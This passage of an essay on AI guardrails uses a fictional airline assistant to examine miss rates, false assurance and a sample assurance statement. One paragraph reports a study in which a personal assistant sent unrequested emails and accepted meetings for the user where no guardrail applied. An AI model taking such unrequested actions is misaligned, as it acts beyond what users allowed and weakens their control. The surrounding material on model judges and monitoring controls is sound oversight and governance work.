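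A guard with miss rate *m* leaves the airline better off only if the amount at stake grows by less than a factor of 1/*m*, which is 10 here. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar argument about catastrophic risk, using the example of a climber whose chalk lets her climb higher and so fall further. It concludes that, under certain assumptions, withholding the safety measure would be better. A simpler option for the airline is to keep the guard and the old refund limit until it has measured the miss rate.

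Extending authority to a new kind of task is riskier still. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compared a personal assistant with and without guardrails. With guardrails, the assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held each one until the user agreed. It overstepped as readily as before on actions that no guardrail covered, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf. So if the airline's assistant handles guarded refunds without violations, that is no evidence that it will behave well with unguarded fee waivers.

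No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a guardrail layer makes buyers, reviewers or managers more confident than they should be. Yan tested enforced rules but did not measure confidence. Elangovan and colleagues measured trust, but their checker could not block anything. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied reactions to guardrails, but only how users feel about refusals. There is almost no evidence about managers. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants reported high willingness to use an agent with safeguards, but the study did not compare it with an agent without them.

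### "Managing appearances"

The strongest claim that guardrails create false assurance comes from Burt, Maietta and Posniewski in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They argue that engineers under time pressure add filters to a general-purpose model and then treat them as the main safety mechanism. The filters have to be cheap and fast, so they catch banned words and obvious abuse. But legal liability usually comes from problems that depend on context, such as plausible but wrong financial advice or a decision that is discriminatory in its effect. They write that a company whose safety strategy "begins and ends with guardrails" may "just be managing appearances".

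All three authors work at Luminos.AI, an AI risk management company, so they stand to gain if readers look for something beyond guardrails. They offer no data on how many companies rely on filters alone. Their description also fits content filters much better than the checks that suit the airline's first two clauses, since a rule that compares a booking time with the clock does enforce a business policy.

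However, the argument holds for clauses 3 and 4, which a filter for banned words cannot enforce. An airline that bought a content filter and told its board that the assistant was "protected by guardrails" would create the appearance of compliance without enforcing those clauses, however low the filter's miss rate.

### What a visible guardrail adds

Defenders of guardrails can reply that a visible check also gives people reasons to examine the assistant more closely. Without a guard, the airline has no record of the violations its assistant attempts. The guard in the running example blocks 2,880 conversations a month, and the airline can read a sample of them to estimate how often its assistant attempts a violation.

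Writing the checks also exposes unclear rules, such as Ryanair's refund policy, in which An and colleagues found a gap. Our airline would have to decide whether a certificate counts as a refund before an engineer could finish the check for clause 1.

Some evidence suggests that visible checks also make people more careful. In the study by Elangovan and colleagues, participants challenged or corrected 6.2 percent of flagged replies when the flags were visible and 2.4 percent when they were hidden, though overall scrutiny did not rise significantly. Two to three weeks after the study, 27 of the 45 said they were more cautious with chatbots. A visible check can thus make the same person more suspicious of flagged replies and less suspicious of the rest.

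These benefits depend on somebody reading the logs and answering the questions, and people with false assurance are less likely to do so. A disclaimer probably won't fix that. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings lowered participants' opinion of a flattering AI but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

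*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that suggests two better remedies. Explanations reduce over-reliance when people can easily check the output, and people rely less on a system if they make their own decision before they see its recommendation. The airline could therefore hide the guard's result until the reviewer has recorded her own decision.

The airline could also test its reviewers for false assurance. Staff would write 400 violations that the guard lets through and mix them into the review queue, with a "passed" mark on a random half. If reviewers caught 40 percent of the unmarked violations and 25 percent of the marked ones, the gap would be too large to be due to chance, and the airline would know that the mark was making reviewers less careful.

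### An assurance statement for the airline

Burt and colleagues suggest that governance teams ask which risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent they are, what evidence exists that they work, and what happens when they fail. Teams can answer these questions for managers and auditors in a short written statement, like the one below for the fictional airline. Its counts are invented, but the intervals are correct for those counts.

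This assurance statement for the customer-service assistant is dated 7 October 2026 and covers September 2026, when the assistant handled 100,000 conversations. Brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

| Clause | Control | Measured result | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund window | The booking system refuses the refund | No forbidden refunds among all 6,000 issued (a complete count) | Certificates given instead of refunds |
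| 2. Confirmation, website and app | The tool check requires a "confirm" press for that exact cancellation | All 4,000 cancellations had a matching record (a complete count) | Customers who press the button by mistake |
| 2. Confirmation, phone | A model judge reads the transcript | Missed 12 of 300 test calls without consent, 4.0% (2.3 to 6.9%); blocked 20 of 1,000 calls with consent, 2.0% (1.3 to 3.1%) | Languages other than English and Spanish |
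| 3. No misleading replies | Lawyers' wording for refund rights, and a model judge for other replies | Employees found 3 misleading conversations among 1,000 random ones that had passed, 0.3% (0.1 to 0.9%) | Misleading omissions that the employees also missed |
| 4. Equal treatment | No check during conversations; an audit every three months | Waivers granted to 40% of 400 English requests and 38% of 400 Spanish ones, a gap of 2 points (−5 to 9) | Differences between groups other than language |

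The statement holds under these conditions:

- Every refund and cancellation goes through the booking system, and the assistant cannot run its own code.
- Customers behave as they did in September. Nobody has tested the phone judge or the reply judge against deliberate attacks.
- If a judge fails or times out, the assistant holds the action and passes the case to an employee. The miss rates count such cases as misses unless the employee's decision is on record.
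- The assistant may refund at most $500 per customer per month. Anyone who wants to raise this limit or add a function needs a new statement first.
- The statement expires on 7 January 2027, or earlier if the airline changes the model, the prompt, a judge, a tool or the fare rules.

The owner is the head of customer operations, who reads the monthly results and can switch off the assistant's refund and cancellation functions.

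The airline should print the count beside the rate for clause 3, because the percentage is easy to underestimate. At this volume, 0.3 percent is about 300 misleading conversations a month, with an interval from roughly 100 to 850. The 2-point gap in the clause 4 audit could also give false assurance, because the data are compatible with English speakers getting waivers 9 points more often.

Before circulating the statement, the airline can show it to a few managers and ask how many misleading conversations they expect next month, and whether the controls would stop the assistant from issuing a certificate worth a whole non-refundable fare. If most of them answer "none" and "yes", the statement is creating false assurance and the airline should rewrite it.
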